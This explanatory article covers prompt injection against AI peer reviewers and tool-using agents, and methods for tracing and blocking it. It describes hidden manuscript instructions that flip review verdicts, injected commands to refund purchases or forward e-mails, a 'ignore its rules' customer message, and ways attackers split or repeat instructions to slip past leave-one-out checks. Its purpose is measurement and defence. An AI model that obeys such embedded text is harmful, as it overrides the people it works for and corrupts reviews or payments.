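The hidden instruction to reject turned 59 per cent of Opus 4's acceptances into rejections, far more than chance could explain. But chance alone might account for all 15 rejections that became acceptances. Authors who hide instructions want to be accepted, and the study provides little evidence on whether hidden instructions can achieve this, because the models had rejected only 77 of the 720 clean files. Choi and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this question, although it comes from a single paper.

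Tomazini and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report it, but the verdict still differed from the first one in 76.8 per cent of cases. A model can report a hidden instruction and still follow it. DeepSeek reported the hidden text in 61.1 per cent of the files but changed its verdict in 99.4 per cent. Opus 4 reported it in 98.8 per cent and changed its verdict in 38.9 per cent.

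*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, with 5,600 trials of ChatGPT and Gemini on computer science papers from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Overall, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78 per cent of cases and Gemini in 86 per cent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) breaks the results down by type of instruction. Instructions to write a positive review succeeded in 93 per cent of cases with ChatGPT and 86 per cent with Gemini, and instructions to write a negative one succeeded in 53 per cent with ChatGPT and 79 per cent with Gemini. Instructions near the beginning of the file succeeded more often than those at the end, by about 14 percentage points with ChatGPT and 10 with Gemini.

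These success rates estimate p1, the probability of the output with the hidden text present. A positive review counts as a success even if the chatbot would have written one anyway. For comparison, Torrielli scored the tone of human reviews of the same papers. ChatGPT's reviews under positive instructions averaged 0.967, human reviews of accepted papers 0.827, and human reviews of rejected papers 0.816. The last two averages are so close that this measure hardly separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The comparison with human reviews also cannot show what ChatGPT would have written about the clean file.

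The missing p0, the acceptance rate without hidden instructions, can matter a great deal. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that hidden instructions raised acceptance to as much as 100 per cent, but also that many models accept more than 95 per cent of papers without them. If p1, the acceptance rate with hidden instructions, is 1, the probability of necessity is 1 − p0. With a p0 of 0.95, the hidden instruction was necessary for only one acceptance in twenty.

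All four of these studies used experiments from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released new models since. Evidence on newer systems is more limited and mixed. *Beyond Imitation*, a study from October 2026, covers several AI review systems and is discussed below. In Gong and colleagues' summarising tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was far more vulnerable to instructions that stayed close to the user's task than to unrelated ones. An instruction to praise a manuscript is close to the reviewer's request, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models ignore it.

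### From the average to one review

An editor who discovers a hidden instruction in a manuscript that has already received a favourable review should first ask whether a model wrote the review. A person reading the page does not see white text, so p1 and p0 are the same for a human review. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that reviewers used AI assistance for at least 15.8 per cent of the reviews at ICLR 2024. For ICLR 2026, Journal Metrics, a website about academic publishing, cites an analysis by the detection company Pangram Labs that classed 21 per cent of reviews as entirely AI-generated, and reports at least some signs of AI assistance in more than half. At such a conference, the editor cannot assume that a person wrote the review unaided. But signs of assistance do not prove that a model received the hidden text, because some reviewers may only have used a chatbot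 to polish their own wording.

Even if the reviewer admits to using a chatbot, the editor still doesn't know p0 for this manuscript, because a strong paper might have received the same recommendation without the instruction. To estimate it, she can remove the hidden text and give the cleaned file to the same model 20 times with the reviewer's original request. If the model never recommends acceptance, p0 is probably below 0.14. Assuming the model nearly always accepts the tampered file, the probability that the instruction was necessary is then at least about 0.86. If the model accepts the cleaned file 19 times, the estimate of that probability falls to 0.05, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.24.

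She should also run the tampered file, because p1 depends on what the reviewer asked for. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions made no difference when he asked the model for negative or critical comments. A reviewer who asked only for a list of weaknesses may therefore have received much the same list from the tampered file as from the clean one.

Average effects can also hide large differences between papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test of several AI review systems on 50 rejected papers, with manipulative text inserted after the conclusion. Even the system with the smallest average change in score had a standard deviation of 1.85 points in its scores, so individual papers moved far from that average. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but an editor could not infer from the small average change that the text had not affected a particular manuscript's score.

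Removing hidden text from a file stops the author from interfering with the review, but the review may still be poor. In Choi and colleagues' study, the models missed at least one planted flaw in about four out of five reviews of clean files. In Tomazini and colleagues' first round, before they inserted any hidden text, most pairs of models agreed barely more often than expected by chance, given their high acceptance rates. An editor who wants to know whether the paper is sound will do better to find another human reviewer than to run the model again.

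### Markers that conferences plant

In 2026, two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, used hidden instructions themselves to catch reviewers who broke their rules on AI. The organisers added invisible text to the papers they sent out for review, telling any language model to include certain phrases in its report. They could then search the reviews for these phrases. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) gives two examples from NeurIPS: "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper".

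With a marker, one review can be enough, because the phrase should almost never appear unless a model has read the hidden text. This means p0 is close to zero, though its exact value depends on the phrase. If one human reviewer in 1,000 would happen to write the phrase, about 50 of 50,000 human reviews would contain it by chance. If the organisers require two unrelated phrases, each equally rare, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.05. Torrielli's marker used Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones, which a human reviewer is unlikely to type by accident. ChatGPT and Gemini inserted it in about 90 per cent of cases.

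A sufficiently rare marker in a review shows that the hidden text reached a model and that the model followed it. That is enough to establish a breach at NeurIPS, whose rules forbid reviewers to upload papers to chatbots. The marker does not show how much of the review the model wrote, whether the reviewer read the paper and agreed with the verdict, or whether the model would have obeyed an author's instruction in the same file. ChatGPT followed Torrielli's marker instructions far more often than instructions to write a harsh review. A missing marker proves little, because models sometimes ignore the instruction and a careful reviewer can delete the phrase.

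Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objects that the traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage the trust that peer review depends on. When he converted a paper to Word, the hidden text became visible, and he rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had written the text. He withdrew the rejection after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same text in all four papers she was reviewing, and in the organisers' copy of her own. She calls the method a poor mechanism that does not address the larger problems of peer review.

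The NeurIPS organisers told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the details without making the method less effective. When reviewers report the hidden text, the organisers ask them not to penalise the paper. This does not help authors whose reviewers blame them for the text without reporting it. Anyone who finds a hidden instruction in a conference paper now has to establish who put it there, for instance by comparing the review copy with the file the authors submitted.

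Nihar Shah, the scientific integrity chair of ICML 2026, defends the method as workable. His team identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI against the rules, and the conference rejected just under 500 papers over such violations, about 2 per cent of all submissions. According to Journal Metrics, these reviewers had submitted papers to the conference themselves. Shah reports "overwhelming support" among researchers, though he is describing his own project. His results also suggest that the chatbots these reviewers used still followed hidden instructions in papers, at least when the instruction was as harmless as including a phrase.

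## Removing parts of the input and running again

An editor who has found a hidden instruction can cut it and compare the reviews with and without it, but often nobody has found one. Suppose the purchasing manager distrusts the assistant's recommendation of the valve supplier, but the annual report has 20,000 words and she has not noticed the white text. Her colleague could divide the report into 200 passages of 100 words, remove one passage at a time and see which removal changes the recommendation. With 20 runs for the full report and 20 for each shortened version, he would need 4,020 runs.

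Researchers have found ways to locate the influential passages with less computation. They have also built automatic checks for agents, which test a risky action by removing parts of the input and running the model again before the agent carries out the action.

### Scoring the answer already on record

The colleague can replace 20 runs with one pass through the model. Software can feed the recorded answer to the model and read off the probability of each token in turn, instead of generating new answers. The product of these probabilities is P(Y | C), the probability of the whole answer Y given the context C, which is all of the model's input.

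Leave-one-out removes one part of the context, X, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, write it as

influence of X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

If removing a passage lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the passage's influence is log 3, or 1.10. A passage that makes no difference scores zero, and one that makes the answer less likely has a negative score. When the answer is a single word such as "yes", the probabilities with and without the passage are p1 and p0, so the lower limit of the probability of necessity is 1 − e^(−influence), or 0.67 in this example.

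For a longer answer, the score depends on the exact wording. Suppose the recommendation has 100 tokens, and removing a harmless passage makes each of them 3 per cent less probable. The whole answer becomes about 20 times less probable (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048), even if the assistant would still recommend the supplier every time, in slightly different words. The colleague should therefore compare the scores of different passages with each other, or score only the words that state the verdict.

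An investigator also needs access to the model's probabilities, and commercial services typically do not let users score a text of their choice. Investigators can use an open model as a stand-in, but the scores then show which passages would have influenced the stand-in.

### Two copies of one instruction

Leave-one-out can fail completely if an attacker repeats an instruction. Suppose the report tells AI systems in two places, A and B, to recommend the supplier, and also contains a harmless sentence, C, about the company's head office. Assume that the assistant recommends the supplier whenever it reads at least one copy of the instruction, and never otherwise. If the colleague removes A or B, the assistant still reads the other copy and recommends the supplier. Removing C makes no difference. The three influences are all 0, so he might conclude that nothing in the report caused the recommendation.

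The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this mistake. The calculation starts with an empty context and adds the parts one at a time, crediting each part with the resulting change in probability. It averages each part's credit over all possible orders. Three parts have six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. A comes before B in three of them and raises the probability from 0 to 1 each time, so its Shapley value is 3/6, or 1/2. B also gets 1/2, and C gets 0.

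An attacker can also split an instruction into two parts that work only together. In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), one planted text states that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!", and another tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Leave-one-out works well here because removing either text stops the attack. Another common test, giving the model each text on its own, finds nothing. The table shows the scores for two hostile parts and a harmless one, using differences in probability rather than log probability.

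| Method | Either hostile part is enough | Both hostile parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Each part alone | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The Shapley value identifies both hostile parts in either case but does not show which case applies. The colleague can find out by running the assistant again with A removed, with B removed, and with both removed.

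A part can also have a high Shapley value without having changed the answer. Wang and colleagues describe a context in which an injected text tells the model to output 22 April 2025 as the release date of a television series, while a genuine sentence gives the same date. The injection's Shapley value would be 1/2, but leave-one-out scores it near zero. Wang and colleagues count the near-zero score as a failure because the injection could have produced the answer by itself. But someone deciding whether hostile text changed the result would want that score, since the model would have given the same date without the injection.

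### Searching a long report

Calculating exact Shapley values for 200 passages requires the probability of the answer under each of the 2²⁰⁰ combinations of passages. Software can instead estimate the values by averaging over a few random orders of adding the passages, but each order still takes about 200 passes through the model.

ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that Wang and colleagues describe and test, removes random selections of passages and records the probability of the answer each time. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

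predicted probability = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₀₀e₂₀₀

Here e₁ is 1 if the first passage was present and 0 if it was absent, and the weight w₁ is that passage's estimated influence. The fitting procedure, Lasso, sets small weights to zero, which suits a report in which only a few passages matter. By default, ContextCite uses 64 random selections, far fewer than the number of passages times the number of orders.

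For the report with two copies of the instruction, an ordinary fit to all eight combinations of A, B and C gives weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. The constant b is 1/4, so the equation predicts an impossible probability of 1.25 when both copies are present. This happens because the equation adds both copies' influences, although the second copy contributes nothing once the first is there.

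TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages. To find five passages among 200, it first divides them into eight groups of 25. It scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores, cuts each in half and scores the halves. After six rounds of scoring, five single passages remain. TracLLM repeats this search with leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the test of each part alone, and gives each passage the highest score it receives. When it calculates Shapley values, it averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions, because a passage may matter only after another has been added.

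Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds every responsible text in two situations: when any one of them is enough to produce the answer, and when the answer requires all of them. The proof assumes that the model's output depends only on those texts and that the investigator asks TracLLM to return at least as many texts as are responsible.

They also tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, they took long documents and inserted, at five random places, an instruction to give a certain wrong answer. The documents in MuSiQue, the dataset shown below, averaged about 11,000 words. In another test, they planted five false texts in a database from which the system retrieved 50 texts per question. Each method had to name five passages. Precision is the share of those passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all passages with planted text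 that the method named.

| Method | Hidden instructions (MuSiQue): precision, recall, time | False texts (HotpotQA): precision, recall, time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17, 0.13, 192 s | 0.27, 0.27, 27 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94, 0.77, 4 s | 0.77, 0.77, 2 s |
| Shapley value, random orders | 0.68, 0.55, 456 s | 0.75, 0.75, 146 s |
| ContextCite, 500 selections | 0.72, 0.60, 411 s | 0.74, 0.74, 170 s |
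| TracLLM | 0.94, 0.77, 404 s | 0.80, 0.80, 135 s |

Leave-one-out does badly because these tests consist mostly of interchangeable copies. Giving the model each passage alone is the simplest method, yet it matches TracLLM on hidden instructions and takes a hundredth of the time. It fails when an attack needs two texts together. In one such test with GPT-4o-mini, its precision was 0.06 and its recall 0.14, compared with 0.43 and 0.95 for TracLLM. An investigator could reasonably try the quick method first and use TracLLM if that finds nothing.

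The Shapley value also did better with more computing time. With 20 random orders instead of five, it reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.78 on the hidden instructions, but took 1,876 seconds per answer.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's internal representation of the current one. The method feeds the recorded answer back into the model and averages the weights that link each input token to the answer. For each passage, it then counts only the few tokens with the highest weights, because attention tends to concentrate on tokens such as full stops and the rest is mostly noise.

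Two copies of an instruction are a problem here too, because they split the attention and each looks less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on random selections of passages, many of which contain only one copy, and averages the results. On the false texts from HotpotQA, it scored 0.95 on both precision and recall in about 10 seconds, while TracLLM again scored 0.80 on both and took over 100 seconds. Attention weights don't show what the model would have written without a passage, so a passage that AttnTrace finds still has to be removed and the model run again to establish that it changed the answer.

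Wang and colleagues did this for TracLLM. With three false texts planted per question, 68 per cent of the answers on HotpotQA contained the attacker's false answer. Removing the five passages that TracLLM identified reduced this to 19 per cent. But the model gave the same false answer to 17 per cent of the questions even without an attack. Those errors correspond to p0, and removing hostile text cannot correct them.

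Such a search gives the manager a short list of suspect passages. Her colleague can read them, choose a clean version and estimate p1 and p0 with new runs.

### Comparing the request with everything else

An agent can send money before anyone thinks of investigating, so a check has to come between its decision and the action. CausalArmor does this for actions that could cause harm, such as sending a message, writing a file or making a payment:

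1. The agent proposes such an action, and CausalArmor holds it back.
2. A small stand-in model computes the probability of the proposed action given the full context, then without the user's request, and then without each tool result in turn.
3. From these probabilities, the software computes the influence of the request and of each tool result, and divides each by the number of tokens in the action.
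4. It flags any tool result whose influence is greater than the influence of the request minus a margin, τ.
5. Another model rewrites the flagged results to remove instructions while keeping the facts.
6. The software blanks out any reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged result, since it may repeat the attacker's instruction. The agent then decides again.

With a margin of zero, CausalArmor flags a tool result only if it influenced the action more than the user's request did. With a larger margin, it flags more results. If CausalArmor flags nothing, the agent carries out the action.

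The banking agent from the first section, which has to look up the user's usual Spotify payment, shows what the comparison can detect. Suppose the payment it proposes has a probability of 0.8 with the full context. The other probabilities in the table are also invented.

| Proposed payment | Probability without the request | Probability without the transactions | Influence of the request | Influence of the transactions |
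|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to an attacker's account | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| 50.0 as the user asked | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| 51.0 because of a planted instruction | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9.0 | 6.7 |

In the first row, the agent would probably make the payment even without a request from the user, so CausalArmor flags the transactions. The other two rows look the same as each other, because in both the agent has no reason to pay anyone without the request and does not know the amount, genuine or not, without the transactions. With a margin of zero, the altered payment would go through. A margin large enough to flag it would also flag the genuine payment, and the model that rewrites the transactions would then have to recognise the instruction.

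Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a benchmark in which the agent serves customers of a simulated online shop. The attacker is another model, which can follow the conversation and rewrite the product catalogue. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.87 to 3.65 per cent. On attack-free tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 73.57 to 70.96 per cent, and it took 38 per cent longer. PiGuard, a trained detector, reduced attack success to 5.57 per cent, but the agent completed only 55.13 per cent of the attack-free tasks.

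These figures do not show whether customers got what they wanted during an attack. The attacker could delete product information that the agent needed, so the agent often could not complete the task however well the defence worked. Kim and colleagues therefore did not report task success under attack for this benchmark.

They also derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds, which rests on two assumptions. The first is that, once the hostile text is gone, the agent prefers the action the user wants to any malicious one, by at least β on the logarithmic scale. The second is that the rewritten text supports the user's action more than any malicious one, by at least γ. For a task with T steps and M possible malicious actions, the limit is

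probability of a successful attack ≤ T × M × e^(−(β + γ))

With 10 steps, 20 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.9 per cent. With β + γ = 5, it is 135 per cent, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Kim and colleagues offer indirect evidence for both assumptions but do not measure β and γ for every malicious action. The second assumption also presupposes that the rewriting worked, which is much of what one would want to know.

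The researchers used Gemma 3 12B as the stand-in. In tests with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, stand-ins with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. Gemma, which is related to Gemini, gave the best combination of speed and security. The researchers warn that an attacker who knows which stand-in a company uses can tune an attack to evade it, so they recommend keeping the stand-in secret or changing it regularly.

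### Masking the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the user's request and leaves the suspect text in place, so the defence doesn't require guessing which tool result is hostile.

Each time the agent proposes its next tool calls, MELON starts a second, masked run. This run receives everything the tools have returned so far, but a neutral request replaces the user's request and the agent's earlier actions. The neutral request asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. MELON then converts each tool call from both runs into a short description and computes how similar the two runs' descriptions are in meaning, so small differences in wording do not matter. If a call by the agent is similar enough to one from the masked run, MELON stops the agent.

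Suppose a user asks for a list of last month's expenses, and both the agent and the model in the masked run propose sending 500 to the same unfamiliar account. The model in the masked run has not read the user's request, so its proposal most likely came from a tool result. The agent proposed the same payment even though it had read the request, which suggests that it was following the tool result too. If only the model in the masked run proposes the payment, the content contains an instruction, but there is no alarm because the agent may have ignored it.

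MELON also keeps the masked run's tool calls from earlier steps, because the two runs may follow the attacker's instruction at different times. The masked run has no other task and starts on the instruction immediately, while an agent in the original run may work on the user's task first.

A harmless call can survive masking if the user wants the agent to follow instructions from elsewhere, such as a to-do list he keeps on a web page. With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks, all of this kind. Zhu and colleagues argue that such tasks are real security risks because the agent would obey whatever the page contained. That may justify asking the user for confirmation, but the match between the two runs is not evidence that anyone has manipulated the agent.

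On AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.06 to 0.24 per cent on GPT-4o, from 15.78 to 0.95 per cent on o3-mini, and from 28.50 to 1.27 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. It required about twice as many model calls and reduced the number of tasks completed. Without any attack, GPT-4o completed 80.41 per cent of the tasks on its own and 68.04 per cent with MELON.

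Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed. In 73 per cent of them, the attacker achieved the goal through the agent's written answer, for instance by getting it to talk the user into an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it cannot detect these attacks. It would also miss the hidden instruction to recommend the valve supplier. Comparing the full responses, including the text, raised the strongest attack's success rate from 0.95 to 17.33 per cent, because the two runs worded their answers differently even when they made the same harmful call.

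They also calculate that the chance of error falls quickly as one combines more masked runs with different neutral requests. If the average similarity is 0.7 for attacks and 0.3 for harmless actions, and the threshold is halfway between, 100 masked runs will miss an attack with a probability of at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. (The paper gives 0.00018, which does not follow from its formula.) But an attack that works through the written answer produces no matching tool calls, so its average similarity is not above the threshold and the guarantee does not apply.

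### Four versions of the same step

When MELON stops an agent, the user loses the rest of the task. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the attacker's influence and let the agent continue. The defence pauses after each tool result and has the model choose the next action under four conditions. None of these actions takes effect during the test.

| | Content as the tool returned it | Content without the suspected instructions |
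|---|---|---|
| With the user's request | What the agent is about to do | Whether it would still do so |
| With a diagnostic question | Which instructions the content contains, and what action they would cause | Whether that action disappears |

The diagnostic question replaces the user's request. It asks the model to say whether the content is meant to control the agent and, if so, to quote the passages word for word and name the action they call for. The software then cuts the quoted passages from the tool result, which produces the content for the second column.

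AgentSentry intervenes if removing the suspected instructions has two effects: the agent drops its planned action when the user's request is in place, and it drops the action those instructions call for when the diagnostic question is in place. Two actions count as the same only if they use the same tool with the same details. The top row compares p1 with p0, using one run for each. Zhang and colleagues use deterministic settings, but a hosted model's output may still vary.

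In one AgentSentry example, a user asks an agent to schedule a lunch. The description of a calendar entry contains an instruction to read the user's unread e-mails, forward them to the attacker and delete the sent message. The diagnostic question exposes this instruction at the first two steps, but the agent only plans to look up a contact and create the lunch appointment. It would do both without the instruction, so AgentSentry lets it continue. At the third step, the agent plans to open the unread e-mails. It doesn't plan this when the instruction is removed, so AgentSentry cuts the instruction, and the agent finishes the task without opening the e-mails.

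AgentSentry was tested against 949 AgentDojo attacks on each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max, and none succeeded. The true success rate of attacks like these could still be as high as 0.39 per cent per model. The agents completed an average of 76.10 per cent of the users' tasks while under attack. AgentSentry intervened in only two to five of the 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. With Qwen3-Max, it increased the average time for a harmless task from 17 seconds to 38.

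An agent that is allowed to continue after an alarm completes many more of the user's tasks. On 560 office tasks under attack, Qwen3-Max completed 92.32 per cent with AgentSentry but only 55.36 per cent with a version that stopped the agent after each alarm. No attack succeeded with either version, so comparing attack success alone would not reveal this difference.

### Results from a rival's tests

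Zhang and colleagues also tested CausalArmor and MELON on AgentDojo. They found an attack success rate of about 12 per cent for CausalArmor on each of their three models, whereas Kim and colleagues, who developed it, report an average of 0.29 per cent. CausalArmor also intervened in 45 to 66 per cent of harmless tasks. An intervention only rewrites some text, so the agent may still complete the task. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 71.13 per cent of harmless tasks under CausalArmor and 78.35 per cent with no defence.

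MELON's low attack success rate held up better. It was 0.95 per cent on GPT-4o, but the agent completed only 30.25 per cent of its tasks under attack, compared with 50.40 per cent without a defence.

The two groups used different agents, attack wordings and versions of AgentDojo, any of which could explain the gap. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own system than a rival's. Until independent researchers repeat the tests, a company that wants to use CausalArmor should test it on its own agent rather than rely on either figure.

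### Influence that removal can miss

An attacker can spread influence over several parts of the input so that removing any one part doesn't reveal it. Two copies of an instruction in separate tool results could get past CausalArmor with a margin of zero, because leave-one-out would give both a score near zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory divide the influence among many parts, but consider this hard to do in ordinary language. In their own tests, CausalArmor withstood attacks spread over several turns. They suggest testing groups of parts together as a possible remedy.

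The influence can also be spread over time. Zhang and colleagues built longer tasks in which hostile text took effect only after 3 to 24 further pieces of content. Of the 96 attacks, 11 succeeded against AgentSentry and 37 against CausalArmor. In half of these tasks, the agent sent a message to the right person, as the user had asked, but first collected information that did not belong in it, and no single step looked wrong. AgentSentry has an additional rule that checks whether the influence of tool results grows over three steps. Of these 48 attacks, 7 succeeded with the rule and 43 without it. Measuring how much each step of a run contributed to the outcome is a separate problem, which calls for replaying the run.

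Removing text can also produce an input that the model would never normally see. If the software deletes the user's request, the model reads tool results that nobody asked for, and Zhu and colleagues found that it may then make arbitrary tool calls that imitate earlier ones. In their test, 2.70 per cent of attacks got through when the request was simply deleted, and 0.95 per cent when it was replaced with the neutral request. CausalArmor deletes the request without replacing it. If the proposed action becomes unlikely merely because the conversation no longer makes sense, the request will seem more influential than it was, and CausalArmor may miss an attack.

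False facts are harder to handle than false instructions. Zhang and colleagues designed 36 attacks against AgentSentry. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two also worked on an agent with AgentSentry. In both, the attacker presented a false recipient as ordinary information. The content contained no instruction for AgentSentry to remove, so the agent made the same mistake in every version that AgentSentry compared. If the attacker in the banking example could insert a false Spotify charge of 51.0 among the transactions, the agent would do what the user asked and still pay the wrong amount. Someone would have to compare the charge with the user's actual bill to notice the error.

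## Replaying an agent's run to find what decided the outcome

An agent can do harm during a run and still give a final answer that looks normal. In an example from *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. The download page contains an attacker's instruction, which the agent follows while it continues with the user's task. It registers a login key that the attacker controls, opens the user's e-mail, verifies the account and clears its own working memory. Someone who checked only whether the release had reached the repository would find nothing wrong.

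AgentTracer starts from a suspicious tool call, such as the one that cleared the memory, and works backwards through the log. It looks for calls that the user's request did not authorise and uses the agent's written reasoning to link them. In tests that mixed logs of successful attacks with ordinary activity, it identified the tool call that brought in the hostile text 94.17 per cent of the time. But it does not rerun the agent, so it cannot show what the agent would have done without the page.

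The harmful tool call may come some time after the agent reads the hostile text. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, attacked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. When the agent obeyed the injected instruction, it acted in the same step as reading it only 29 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on AgentDojo began to steer the agent at or right after the first contaminated tool result, and a minority did so one or two turns later. Both findings can be true, because an agent may turn to the attacker's task at once and still need several look-ups before it can send money.

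The step that does the damage may also differ from the step where the agent decided on it. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a customer messages a support agent, telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call moves the money, but it only carries out the decision the agent made in the step before.

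### Redrawing one step

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's open-source tool, treats a run as a chain:

s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

The starting state, s₀, contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the messages so far. At each step the model samples an action, a, from its probability distribution, and a tool returns a result, o. Both become part of the state for the next step. The investigator defines the outcome, y, as a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the agent issued an improper refund and 0 otherwise.

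To measure how much step k mattered, the tool does the following:

1. It restores the state before step k, keeping all earlier actions as recorded.
2. The same model chooses its action at step k again.
3. The agent continues from there to the end of the run.
4. The tool repeats this many times and counts how often the run ends badly.
5. It compares this rate with the recorded outcome and computes a 95% interval for the difference.

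Suppose the support agent decides to refund in 40 per cent of the runs in which it reads this message, and always issues the refund once it has decided to. These invented figures would give the following results.

| Step redrawn | Continuations that end in a refund | Effect (recorded outcome minus this rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| 2. Decide to refund | 40% | 60 points |
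| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

### Why an early step seems to matter

Looking up the order had no bearing on the decision, but redrawing that step has the same effect as redrawing the decision itself, because the agent then makes every later choice again, including the one at step 2. The size of an effect therefore doesn't show which step decided the outcome.

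Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has an interval excluding zero. This is the last point where a new choice could still have rescued the run. In the example, the rule selects step 2.

The selected step can depend on the number of continuations. Suppose the agent, having decided to refund, would still back out at step 3 in 5 per cent of continuations. Twenty continuations would usually be too few to detect this, so the rule would still select step 2. With 500, the interval for step 3 would exclude zero and the rule would select step 3, although step 2 has a far larger effect. An investigator should therefore look at the effect of every step, not only the selected one.

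Isolating a step's own effect would require the later steps to use the same random draws in every continuation. Shah leaves this for future work because it is hard to do once the texts have diverged.

### Tests with a known answer

Shah tested the method on two small artificial models of a run, each with a planted cause. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome. The method selected that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect.

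In the other, the run ended badly only if two steps both went wrong. Here Shah used the Shapley value to divide responsibility between the steps. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and close to zero for a third, irrelevant step. The shares added up to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91.

The exact total is 1 − q², where q is the probability that a redrawn step goes wrong. A total of 0.91 implies that q is 0.3. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure would recur only 9 per cent of the time, a reduction of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step would reduce the failure rate by 0.70. Adding these effects gives 1.61, which counts some of the responsibility twice. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step, although the failure required both.

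Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Shah validated the method only on these two synthetic models. Shah also shows a report in which the tool selects the decision step for a support agent that followed an injection. The result is plausible, but it comes from a demonstration with mock tools, not a test of accuracy on real runs.

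### Changing the hostile text instead of the step

Redrawing a step leaves the hostile text in the agent's history. If the customer's message always makes the agent issue a refund, the run ends in a refund whichever step the tool redraws. All the effects are then zero, so the rule selects no step, even though the message may be entirely responsible for the refund.

An investigator has to change the text to find out whether it mattered. Causal Agent Replay can also replace a tool result, edit the history, force a particular action or switch to a different model. For the banking agent that paid 51.0 instead of 50.0, the investigator could restore the point at which the agent received the list of transactions, then run the agent from there 20 times with the planted subject line and 20 times with a clean one. The two rates of wrong payments estimate p1 and p0 from that point on, with everything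 the agent did before held fixed.

The investigator needs to restore the run to a point before the agent acted on the hostile text. If she cuts the attacker's instruction from the history after the agent has registered the login key, the agent will continue with a clean history, but the attacker will still have access to the account. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, such a comparison measures the effect of what the agent sees, given the damage already done. To measure the total effect, she would have to go back to before the damage, or repair both the history and the account.

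Another possible test keeps the words the same and changes their apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented identical false claims either as a model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the source raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. If an injection poses as a message from the user, an investigator could replay the run with the same text shown as plain tool output and see whether the agent still obeys.

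### How much is decided when the agent reads the injection

Jia and colleagues used replay to find out when an agent decides to obey an injection. They took AgentDojo runs in which the agent had encountered an injection and restored each one to the step where the injection first appeared. They let the agent continue from each restored state, usually eight times if it acted without reasoning first and four times if it reasoned, and recorded whether it ever obeyed the injection.

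Let p(s) be the probability that the agent obeys from state s. This is p1 for the rest of the run. If the overall share of continuations in which it obeys is ȳ, the share of the outcome variance already fixed when the agent reads the injection is

V = (variance of p(s) between states) / (ȳ × (1 − ȳ))

The denominator of V is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome. V is 1 if the agent always obeys from some states and never from the others, and 0 if it obeys at the same rate from all of them. For example, if the agent obeys 98 per cent of the time from half the states and 2 per cent from the rest, V is 0.92. If the rates are 90 and 10 per cent, V is 0.64.

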